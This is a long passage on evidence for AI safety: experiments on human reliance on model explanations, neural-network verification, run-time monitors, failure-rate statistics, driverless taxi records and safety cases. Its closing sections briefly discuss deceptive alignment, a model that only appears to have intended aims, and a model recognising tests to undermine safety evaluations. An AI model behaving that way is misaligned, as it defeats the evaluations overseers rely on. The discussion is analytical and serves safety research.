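Bansal and colleagues tested 1,626 online workers on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted scored 88%, which was not significantly different.

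On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to trust the model less on these reviews because most of its mistakes were obvious. They also tested explanations written by a person, which did not significantly improve accuracy, so better explanations of the same kind may not solve the problem.

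Hospital clinicians had similar difficulties in a randomised experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without a model. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap showed which areas of the X-ray the model had used.

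The researchers also built deliberately biased models. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The improvement of about 2.3 points was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have helped a little or done further harm. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. For example, a radiologist needs to know that shading on the bones is a warning about the model.

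A wrong suggestion can greatly reduce users' accuracy even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

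Recent experiments show the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance (accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the advice was presented. But they did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither text nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to tell when to follow the system.

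### Why ratings are a poor measure

Asking users whether they trust an explanation is much easier than measuring their decisions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a survey of 97 clinicians who rated one type of heatmap highly for trust and ease of understanding. In another study in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model, and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap, but the improvement from adding the heatmap was not significant. The two studies used different kinds of heatmap, but the survey's ratings could not have shown whether the kind it covered improved diagnosis.

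Ratings can also differ from behaviour within a single experiment. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the readable two-feature formula than in the eight-feature black box, but followed both equally closely. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the best-liked explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but such explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians grew more confident during the experiment, but adding explanations did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their stated trust in it.

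High trust is desirable only if the model is trustworthy. User satisfaction still matters, because people may ignore a display they dislike, but measuring it cannot replace counting the model errors that users accept.

### The pooled evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

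Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). In one study, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, a model scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. With the same design, but on fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the model 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the model.

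In October 2026, the same three researchers published a larger analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

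This is weaker evidence for explanations than the p-value suggests. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work. A larger gain over unaided people also does not show that explanations help anyone catch errors.

### When explanations help

Some experiments do show that explanations help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with a model's predictions and 82.7% when they also had explanations. The gain was significant but small. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22.

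The format of an explanation can also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis without an explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications did not significantly improve accuracy. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their own in 63% to 80% of cases.

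Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the plain answer. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% without an explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), which could explain part of the gain. The gain remained after they adjusted for this statistically, but they found no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

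*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that these results are mixed because an explanation helps only as far as it lets someone verify the answer. For example, a person can check a route drawn through a maze faster than they can find one. But a heatmap on a chest X-ray saves little work, because the radiologist still has to read the film to decide whether the lung has collapsed. Fok argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

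Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to test how effort affects over-reliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and they found conditions in which explanations did reduce over-reliance. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and the user loses ten minutes for each error they accept. A user who accepts every answer then loses an average of 30 seconds per case. A ten-second check that catches the errors is worth the user's time, but a two-minute check is not. In a hospital, most of the harm from an error falls on the patient, so a busy doctor may check less than the patient would want.

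An explanation that people can check does not have to be faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, if a model solves a maze and shows its route, people can check whether the route is open or blocked, however the model found it. This may be enough for accepting or rejecting one answer, but not for finding a fault in the model or contesting a refusal.

### When the operator has seconds

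The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment had no time limit. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, which take about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A pilot with ten seconds could read about 40 words, with no time left to check them. The format that worked best for the radiologists would therefore be useless to that pilot. Under EASA's draft framework, explanations in the cockpit should also arrive at a suitable time.

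A test for such operators has to impose the real deadline and the other work they would be doing. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) comes close to this for emergency medicine. Thirty-five clinicians worked through 12 time-critical cases in which a voice gave the information bit by bit and the display updated as it arrived. In some cases the display only organised the information, and in others it also recommended an action. The simulated system was right 75% of the time. Comparing the two displays lets researchers tell whether a recommendation adds anything to a clear summary of the facts. Testers should also record how long each decision takes and whether the operator misses something elsewhere while reading.

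In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched software control a simulated sector while a display showed which aircraft the software treated as relevant. One controller noticed that the software was accounting for the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots. The controller could check this by looking at the traffic, without reading an argument. But the controllers were only observing and thinking aloud, so the sessions do not show how many mistakes they would catch while handling traffic themselves.

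Operators can learn in training, before they face an urgent decision, which conditions make the model fail. When one of those conditions occurs, the display can give a short warning, like the message about the unusual apartment.

### Laws that rely on a human overseer

These experiments suggest that an overseer who can interpret a system's output, as the EU AI Act requires, may still rely on it too much. A provider could supply a clear explanation that overseers like but that leads them to accept more errors. The American exemption for clinical software has a similar weakness, because a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation may still not notice that the recommendation is wrong.

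Authorities could instead ask what share of known errors overseers reject under realistic conditions, with and without the explanation. They could also ask what else the provider tried. Requiring overseers to record their own judgement first might help, as it may have done in the third apartment experiment. But it could also make the model's suggestions less useful, since Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy mainly when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis.

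When a model is more accurate than its overseer, letting the overseer veto its decisions may make them worse on average. Legislators may still want a person to be accountable, to hear objections, or to consider facts the model does not have. Those are good reasons for oversight, but they are not evidence that the overseer will catch the model's mistakes.

Authorities also cannot assume that overseers will learn from experience. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The physicians saw the result of each treatment and could have worked out from these results that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so. Feedback in most real work is slower and less complete, so an organisation that relies on human oversight should keep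 testing its overseers with known errors after the system enters service.

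## Safety evidence that does not depend on explanation

If a developer cannot explain a network well enough and cannot count on overseers to catch its errors, the developer needs evidence of safety that does not require understanding the network's reasoning. A program can prove that the outputs stay within limits for a whole range of inputs, or check every input if there are few enough. A monitor can switch control to a simpler system when the network receives unfamiliar input. Tests and records of use can put an upper bound on the likely failure rate.

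### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

A test runs the network on one input at a time, whereas a verifier starts from a range of inputs and calculates the range of outputs. For example, in the unit used earlier, max(0, 0.5x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 0.1), x₁ might vary from 0.7 to 0.9 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. The sum is smallest, at 0.09, when x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.3, and largest, at 0.43, when x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 0.1. The output therefore stays between 0.09 and 0.43 for all the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

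The verifier repeats this layer by layer, but the ranges can become much too wide. Suppose a small network computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

for x between −1 and 1. Each term can be as high as 1, so the calculated upper limit is 2. The true maximum is 1, because one of the terms is always 0. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, the verifier splits the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In each half one term disappears and the limit falls to 1, which completes the proof. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of units that are on and off, so a useful verifier has to rule out most of them in bulk.

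### Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 GB, then replaced the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 MB. Each network had 300 units and used the distance, direction and speeds of the two aircraft to score five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

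The researchers wrote down ten properties and searched for inputs that violated them. Two properties require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The verifier proved both for all 42 networks it checked. It also proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing, but timed out on the other four.

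It also found an input for which one network gave inconsistent advice, confirming a fault that had appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain that network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, which meant the requirement was wrong. Finding such errors before certification is also useful.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. For problems of this kind, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If 1 means true and 0 means false, a network can compute "A or B or C" as

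y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C))

A puzzle consists of many such statements, and the network adds up their values of y. The total can reach the number of statements only if some choice of true and false satisfies them all. So a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach that number could also quickly solve every puzzle of this type.

The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. After the verifier had split about 10% of the units, it could often settle the rest without further splitting. Levy and Perl (2026) nevertheless conclude in *Bounding the Black Box* that formal verification is intractable for networks of more than a few thousand units, but recent results suggest that this is too pessimistic for some properties.

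### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems included these:

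| Network | Number of weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for drones (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays stable, or moves in the right direction, when sensor readings change |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | The class stays the same when every pixel changes slightly |
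| Objects seen by an indoor robot | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The class stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (VGG-16) | 138 million | The class stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

Developers can't take the winner's 94% as the chance that a verifier will settle their own question, because participants proposed the problems and had removed the easy ones for several image networks. Networks can also lose accuracy when developers train them to be verifiable. One network was right on 83.5% of small photographs. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was right and would stay the same if each pixel changed by at most 2/255 of the brightness scale. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 was right on only 57.2% of the photographs,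 and the proofs covered 35.5%.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the verifier in fourth place and 955 from an early prototype. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool. But on most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another verifier finds a counterexample. A proof about exact numbers also may not hold for the rounded arithmetic of a real computer. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, and an assessor could ask a supplier for such proofs.

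### A proof needs a stated property

Developers train networks to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write "recognise every pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values. For a proof, they can only specify a narrower property, such as that a detector that finds the pedestrian in one photograph still finds them when each pixel changes slightly. In the competition's object-detection problems, at least one of the network's boxes had to keep identifying the same object. Such a proof does not cover a pedestrian in a different coat or pose. Similarly, a verifier cannot prove that the X-ray network finds collapsed lungs on films from portable scanners, because nobody has a formula for what a collapsed lung looks like.

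Some researchers avoid this problem by using a second network that generates images. One set of competition problems uses a generator that produces the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A verifier can then check a range of distances and surroundings at once. The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these resemble images from a real camera.

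### Checking every possible input

When a system has few enough possible inputs, a developer can try them all. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and another that advises climbs and descents. For each system, an existing table gives the right advice at every point on a grid of situations. The researchers trained networks to reproduce the table, ran them at every grid point, and stored the right advice wherever a network differed from it. In use, the program checks these exceptions first and runs the network only if none matches.

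The turning system has 40 networks, each covering 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings, or 53,792 grid points. On average, the networks were right at 99.65% of the points, and the complete system took up 4.76 MiB. The climbing system has nine networks with about four million points each. They were right at 97.77% of the points, and the list of exceptions that corrects their errors took up 221 of the system's 223 MiB. A less accurate network would need a longer list, but the advice at the grid points would still be correct.

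Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's demand for a generalisation bound, because the gap is zero across the whole grid. But real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point. The program rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original systems interpolated, so the guarantee does not cover situations between points. An earlier version from 2021 used verifiers to prove agreement over whole regions. Both versions also inherit any mistake in the table.

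The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The simplified turning system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, roughly 22,000 times as many as the simplified version. The method cannot be used for images, because even a ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ versions, and no table lists the right answer for each.

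### Monitors that hand over to a simpler system

A run-time monitor checks a network while it is in use. One common type compares the network's internal activity h for a new input with its activity on the training data, which has average μ and covariance Σ:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

A large d means the activity is unusual, even if each value is ordinary on its own. When d exceeds a threshold, a simpler system takes over. A car might slow to a stop, and a hospital might send the film straight to a radiologist. The safety case then depends less on the network and more on the monitor and the handover, as with conventional backups in aviation and industrial control.

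Lowering the monitor's threshold catches more unfamiliar films but also flags more familiar ones. A hypothetical hospital takes 1,000 films a day, 50 of them of an unfamiliar kind. With a high threshold, the monitor flags 80% of the unfamiliar films and 1% of the others. It misses ten unfamiliar films and gives radiologists about 50 extra films to read immediately. With a lower threshold, it flags 95% of the unfamiliar films and 10% of the others. It misses only two or three unfamiliar films but gives radiologists more than 140 extra films.

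A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can miss wrong answers on familiar ones. For example, a network that relies on a corner label can misread an ordinary X-ray film without triggering the monitor. The monitor can also miss an unfamiliar film if the network's early layers have already discarded whatever makes it different. On the road, a handover triggered by the monitor must leave enough time to act, because a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres every second.

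### How many trials a rare failure needs

Testers can also treat the whole system, including its monitor and backup, as a closed box and count failures. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

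n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n. If the hospital group tests the network on 60 films of collapsed lungs from the third hospital's portable scanners and it misses none, the group can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such films. A single miss would raise the limit to almost 8%.

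To show a failure rate of one in a billion, testers need about three billion trials without a failure. Aviation engineers use this rate, per flight hour, for catastrophic failures, and three billion hours is about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the alternative of combining several less reliable versions and assuming that they fail independently. For example, suppose a network fails once in 100,000 hours. If its backup fails independently in one of every 100,000 cases, the pair fails once in ten billion hours. But if the backup fails in 1% of the cases where the network fails, the pair fails once in ten million hours. Testers would need an enormous number of trials to distinguish these two cases.

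Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. If the developer changes the software, the earlier miles may not count as evidence for the new version.

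### The crash record of driverless taxis

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. The public case for driverless taxis is based largely on injury records. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the taxis with human drivers in the same areas, leaving out motorways. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

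Kusano and colleagues worked for Waymo. The crash figures for human drivers come from police reports, which omit many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. The comparison group also includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars. The record therefore does not show that the taxis are safer than a sober driver in a new car with automatic braking.

Deaths are still too rare to show much about how Waymo's taxis compare with human drivers. By September 2025 the taxis had driven a total of 127 million miles. Human drivers would cause one or two deaths over that distance, at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. Even a record with no deaths would show only that the taxis' death rate is below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human rate.

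A low crash rate can also hide a systematic fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. Such a fault hardly affects the crash rate unless a taxi hits a child, so regulators need to look at traffic violations and near misses as well as injuries.

### A proposal to certify networks by sampling

Levy and Perl want regulators to require this kind of statistical evidence for approval. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the system's failure probability is no higher than δ in those conditions. Assessors would not need the network's weights, and anyone could repeat the test after an update. The authority would also have to state openly how much risk it accepts, which the EU AI Act does not require.

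The sampling method RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and, for each one, records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be converted to one, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest. A second method, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin of error. RoMA's estimates took less than 16 minutes and were within 1% of the exact failure probability on small networks where researchers could calculate it.

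Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with automatic emergency braking but give no measured results. They set δ at one in a billion per hour, which the authority would divide among hazards such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. The developer then compares δ with the probability of error on a single altered image. These two figures are not directly comparable, because a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour.

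The statistics are a bigger obstacle. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand samples rarely include one even four deviations out, so they cannot show whether the curve is still accurate at six. Hoeffding's inequality is also impractical here, because a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, hundreds of millions of times more than counting trials without a failure requires.

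Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate does not cover unfamiliar conditions, which they would detect with a run-time monitor. The proposal is more realistic for modest targets. For example, to show at 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a developer needs about 4,600 representative trials without a failure.

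## Judging whether the evidence is enough

A certifier who has test results, proofs, attribution maps and user experiments for a network must still decide whether together they justify using it. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to organise that decision, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a main claim and uses an argument to divide it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The case should also state what doubt remains. For the hospital group's X-ray network, the main claim might be that fewer urgent films wait in the ordinary queue with the network than without it.

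| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses few urgent films | A test on 800 urgent films | Some kinds of film may do much worse than the average |
| The test result will hold in use | The test films come from all three hospitals, and the network relies on signs of disease | The network may also rely on something that changes |
| Radiologists reject wrong marks and keep correct ones | An experiment with and without shading | Their habits may change after some months |
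| The hospitals will notice and correct a fault | Stored films, scores and model versions, with regular counts of missed films | A rare fault may take a long time to appear |

Interpretability evidence can help with all four. It is most useful for finding faults that weaken the first claim, because a developer can check each suspected fault with another test and loses little if an explanation was wrong.

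The second claim is much harder to support. Someone who knew exactly what the network relied on could say which differences between the test films and later ones are harmless. But neither attribution maps nor sparse autoencoders can show that the network uses nothing beyond the features they identify.

For the third claim, the shading must pass the test of use in the group's requirement sheet. For the fourth, explanations can help an investigator. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation says that aviation investigators aim to establish what happened and prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame. An explanation that identifies a cause without suggesting where it could recur would serve only the first of those aims.

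### A review of the X-ray network

Suppose the group has now tested the network on 800 urgent films, 700 from the two original hospitals and 100 from the third. All the figures in this review are invented. The network scores 40 of them below 0.7, so it misses 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the hazard analysis allows a miss rate of up to 7%, the network passes.

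However, 15 of the 40 missed films come from the third hospital. The miss rate is 15% there and 3.6% (25 of 700) elsewhere. With 100 films, the margin of error for the third hospital is about 7 points, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the true rate there were 5%, only about one in 7,000 samples of 100 films would contain 15 or more misses. The group had also worried about this hospital before the test, so it did not single it out after seeing the results. The overall miss rate of 5% also depends on how many films come from each hospital. If half of all urgent films came from the third hospital, the same network would miss about 9%.

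The developers then produce attribution maps for the missed films at the third hospital. On most of them, the area that lowered the score most is a metal marker in the corner, which technicians there place on every film from a portable scanner. Forty of the 100 urgent films have the marker. The network misses 13 of these 40 and 2 of the other 60.

This is strong evidence of a problem with bedside films, but weaker evidence that the marker causes it. Films with the marker also have a different exposure and usually show sicker patients lying down, and any of these differences could lower the score. Maps can also highlight a clue that the network doesn't use.

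To separate the causes, the developers should change only the marker. They can replace it with matching background on the 40 bedside films and paste it onto the 675 films that the network caught at the original hospitals. As a control, they can make changes of the same size in an empty corner. If the marker is responsible, removing it should bring most of the 13 missed films above 0.7, and adding it should push some of the 675 below it. The control should have little effect. If removing the marker changes nothing, the maps were misleading and the developers should look at exposure next.

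If 11 of the 13 films recover, the developers should look in the training data for the cause of the problem. Perhaps the original hospitals used a similar marker for routine checks after surgery, which were rarely urgent. In that case, the network learned a real pattern that is dangerous to rely on at another hospital, much like the link between asthma and survival.

Whether to refuse, restrict or approve the network also depends on what happens without it. At the third hospital, ward doctors currently telephone the radiologist about patients who worry them. Suppose these calls bring forward 36 of the 40 urgent bedside films but only 34 of the other 60 urgent films, because the doctors know how ill the bedside patients are. The rest wait four hours.

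| Decision for the third hospital | Urgent bedside films that wait (of 40) | Other urgent films that wait (of 60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse: doctors' calls only | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Approve: the network replaces the calls | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Restrict: calls for bedside films, the network for the others | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Full approval would halve the number of urgent films that wait, but more than triple it among bedside patients, for whom delay is most dangerous. Refusal would protect those patients but leave 26 others waiting. The group should therefore approve the network at the two original hospitals and restrict it to films from fixed scanners at the third. The network missed two of 60 films, but the sample is small and the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%. Even at that rate, only about seven of those 60 films would wait, compared with 26 today.

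To lift the restriction, the developers could crop out the marker or retrain the network, then test the new version on new bedside films. They can't reuse the 40 they used to find and correct the fault. Requiring the network to catch all of 60 new urgent films would be too strict, because a network with a true miss rate of 3.6% would pass only about one time in nine. The group should plan to collect several hundred films and allow a few misses.

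### Full interpretability before deployment

A regulator could refuse any network whose workings nobody fully understands. The best reason to do so is that tests may miss the most serious failures. Barez and colleagues point out that standard measures, such as having testers attack a model, are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the aims its developers intended. Vinuesa and colleagues make a similar argument about engineering, where extreme events are often rare in training data. They say that only someone who has identified the underlying mechanisms can predict what will happen under new conditions.

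But nobody can yet meet this standard for a network large enough to read X-rays, so in practice the policy would ban such networks. At the third hospital, the ban would leave 30 urgent films waiting instead of six. A regulator that counts only the patients harmed by an opaque system will overlook the 24 additional patients left waiting, because their records will contain no faulty output.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine itself often relies on treatments that no one can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still only partly understand how lithium works. Medical theories that seemed to explain why a treatment worked have often turned out to be wrong. London concluded that putting explanation ahead of accuracy could harm patients, and that regulators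 should limit each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

This is a strong argument against a ban, but the comparison with drugs has a weakness. Aspirin has the same chemistry in every hospital, while a network's accuracy can depend on where technicians put a marker. So a good trial of a network at one hospital is weaker evidence that it will work at the next, unless someone knows what the network relies on.

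Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient. Doctors who see a heatmap often assume that the network found what they would have looked for in the highlighted area. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, but still saw a use for explanations in developing and auditing models. The X-ray review fits this view, since the maps helped the developers find a cause, but a radiologist could not have used them to judge whether to trust a particular score.

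### Proof of outcomes alone

A regulator could instead ignore how a network works and require proof that it fails rarely enough. Levy and Perl say this would separate a value judgement about how much risk to accept from an engineering measurement. A later test against the same limit would either confirm or invalidate the certificate, which is a clearer result than any explanation method offers.

Levy and Perl point to aviation, where they report no commercial crash attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under the standard DO-178. But they also say that the standard requires a fully traceable development process. Aviation's record therefore supports combining limits on failure with evidence from inside the software, but doesn't show that counting failures alone would be enough.

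An outcome test also covers only what its designers choose to check. The X-ray network passed when tested on all 800 films together but failed at one hospital. The group discovered this by comparing hospitals, which is also an outcome test and doesn't require an explanation of the network's decisions. The maps then suggested a cause that the group could test and warned of possible failures at other hospitals whose technicians use such markers. Without the maps, testers would have to guess which of the many possible groups of films to check.

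Proof of a low average error rate also does little to help the person who suffers an error. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued that people need explanations from the institutions that make decisions about them, so that they can correct mistakes, adapt to the rules and hold someone accountable. If a lender's network wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, each of them needs to know which fact to dispute.

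Ploug and Holm applied a similar idea to medicine in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), arguing that patients should be able to contest a diagnosis made with AI. To do so, patients need information about the system's use of their data, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work is divided between it and the doctors. A hospital could supply much of this from documents and tests. Contestability is therefore a good reason not to rely on outcomes alone, but it does not require full interpretability.

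### An explanation for each purpose

The remaining policy is to require an explanation only where someone needs one for a specific task, and to test whether it works for that task. A borrower who is refused a loan would get a statement of what would have changed the decision, and an investigator would get the stored input and the model version. The advantage of this policy is that suppliers can provide what it requires and assessors can check it.

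The main risk is that a supplier chooses the purposes and leaves out those it cannot meet. A file full of successful explanation tests could then create false confidence when nobody has examined the worst hazard. To prevent this, the regulator or purchaser should derive the purposes from the hazard analysis. If the supplier can't meet one of them, the use should become narrower, as it did for bedside films.

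With that condition, this is the most defensible of the three policies, but it has to include outcome tests. A perfect explanation of why the network misses 15% of urgent X-rays would not help the patients who wait. How much accuracy to give up for an explanation should depend on who bears the consequences of an error. An applicant can lose a loan through a mistake that nobody else will look for, so the right to an explanation can justify some loss of average accuracy. A radiologist eventually reads every X-ray whether or not the network prioritises it, so there is less reason to make patients wait longer for a more readable model.

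### Models whose uses nobody can list

These policies all assume a stated use. People can ask a general-purpose language model to summarise a patient's notes, write software or work alone for hours, so its developer cannot test every use in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways when employees began limited use of it in July. The company's pre-release tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

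Developers of the most capable models cannot list all the uses, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that they should still be able to explain why they consider the models safe enough to develop or deploy. They can base this argument on the worst things a model might do and what would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that the developers did not intend. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment Anthropic does not know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour.

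Anthropic supports the claim about unknown misalignment with experience from earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It describes the conclusion from each as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four sources of evidence justify "very unlikely" only if they would fail for different reasons, just as a backup adds little safety if it fails along with the main system. A model that recognises tests could undermine more than one of them, and Anthropic says in its list of limitations that it may have underestimated this ability.

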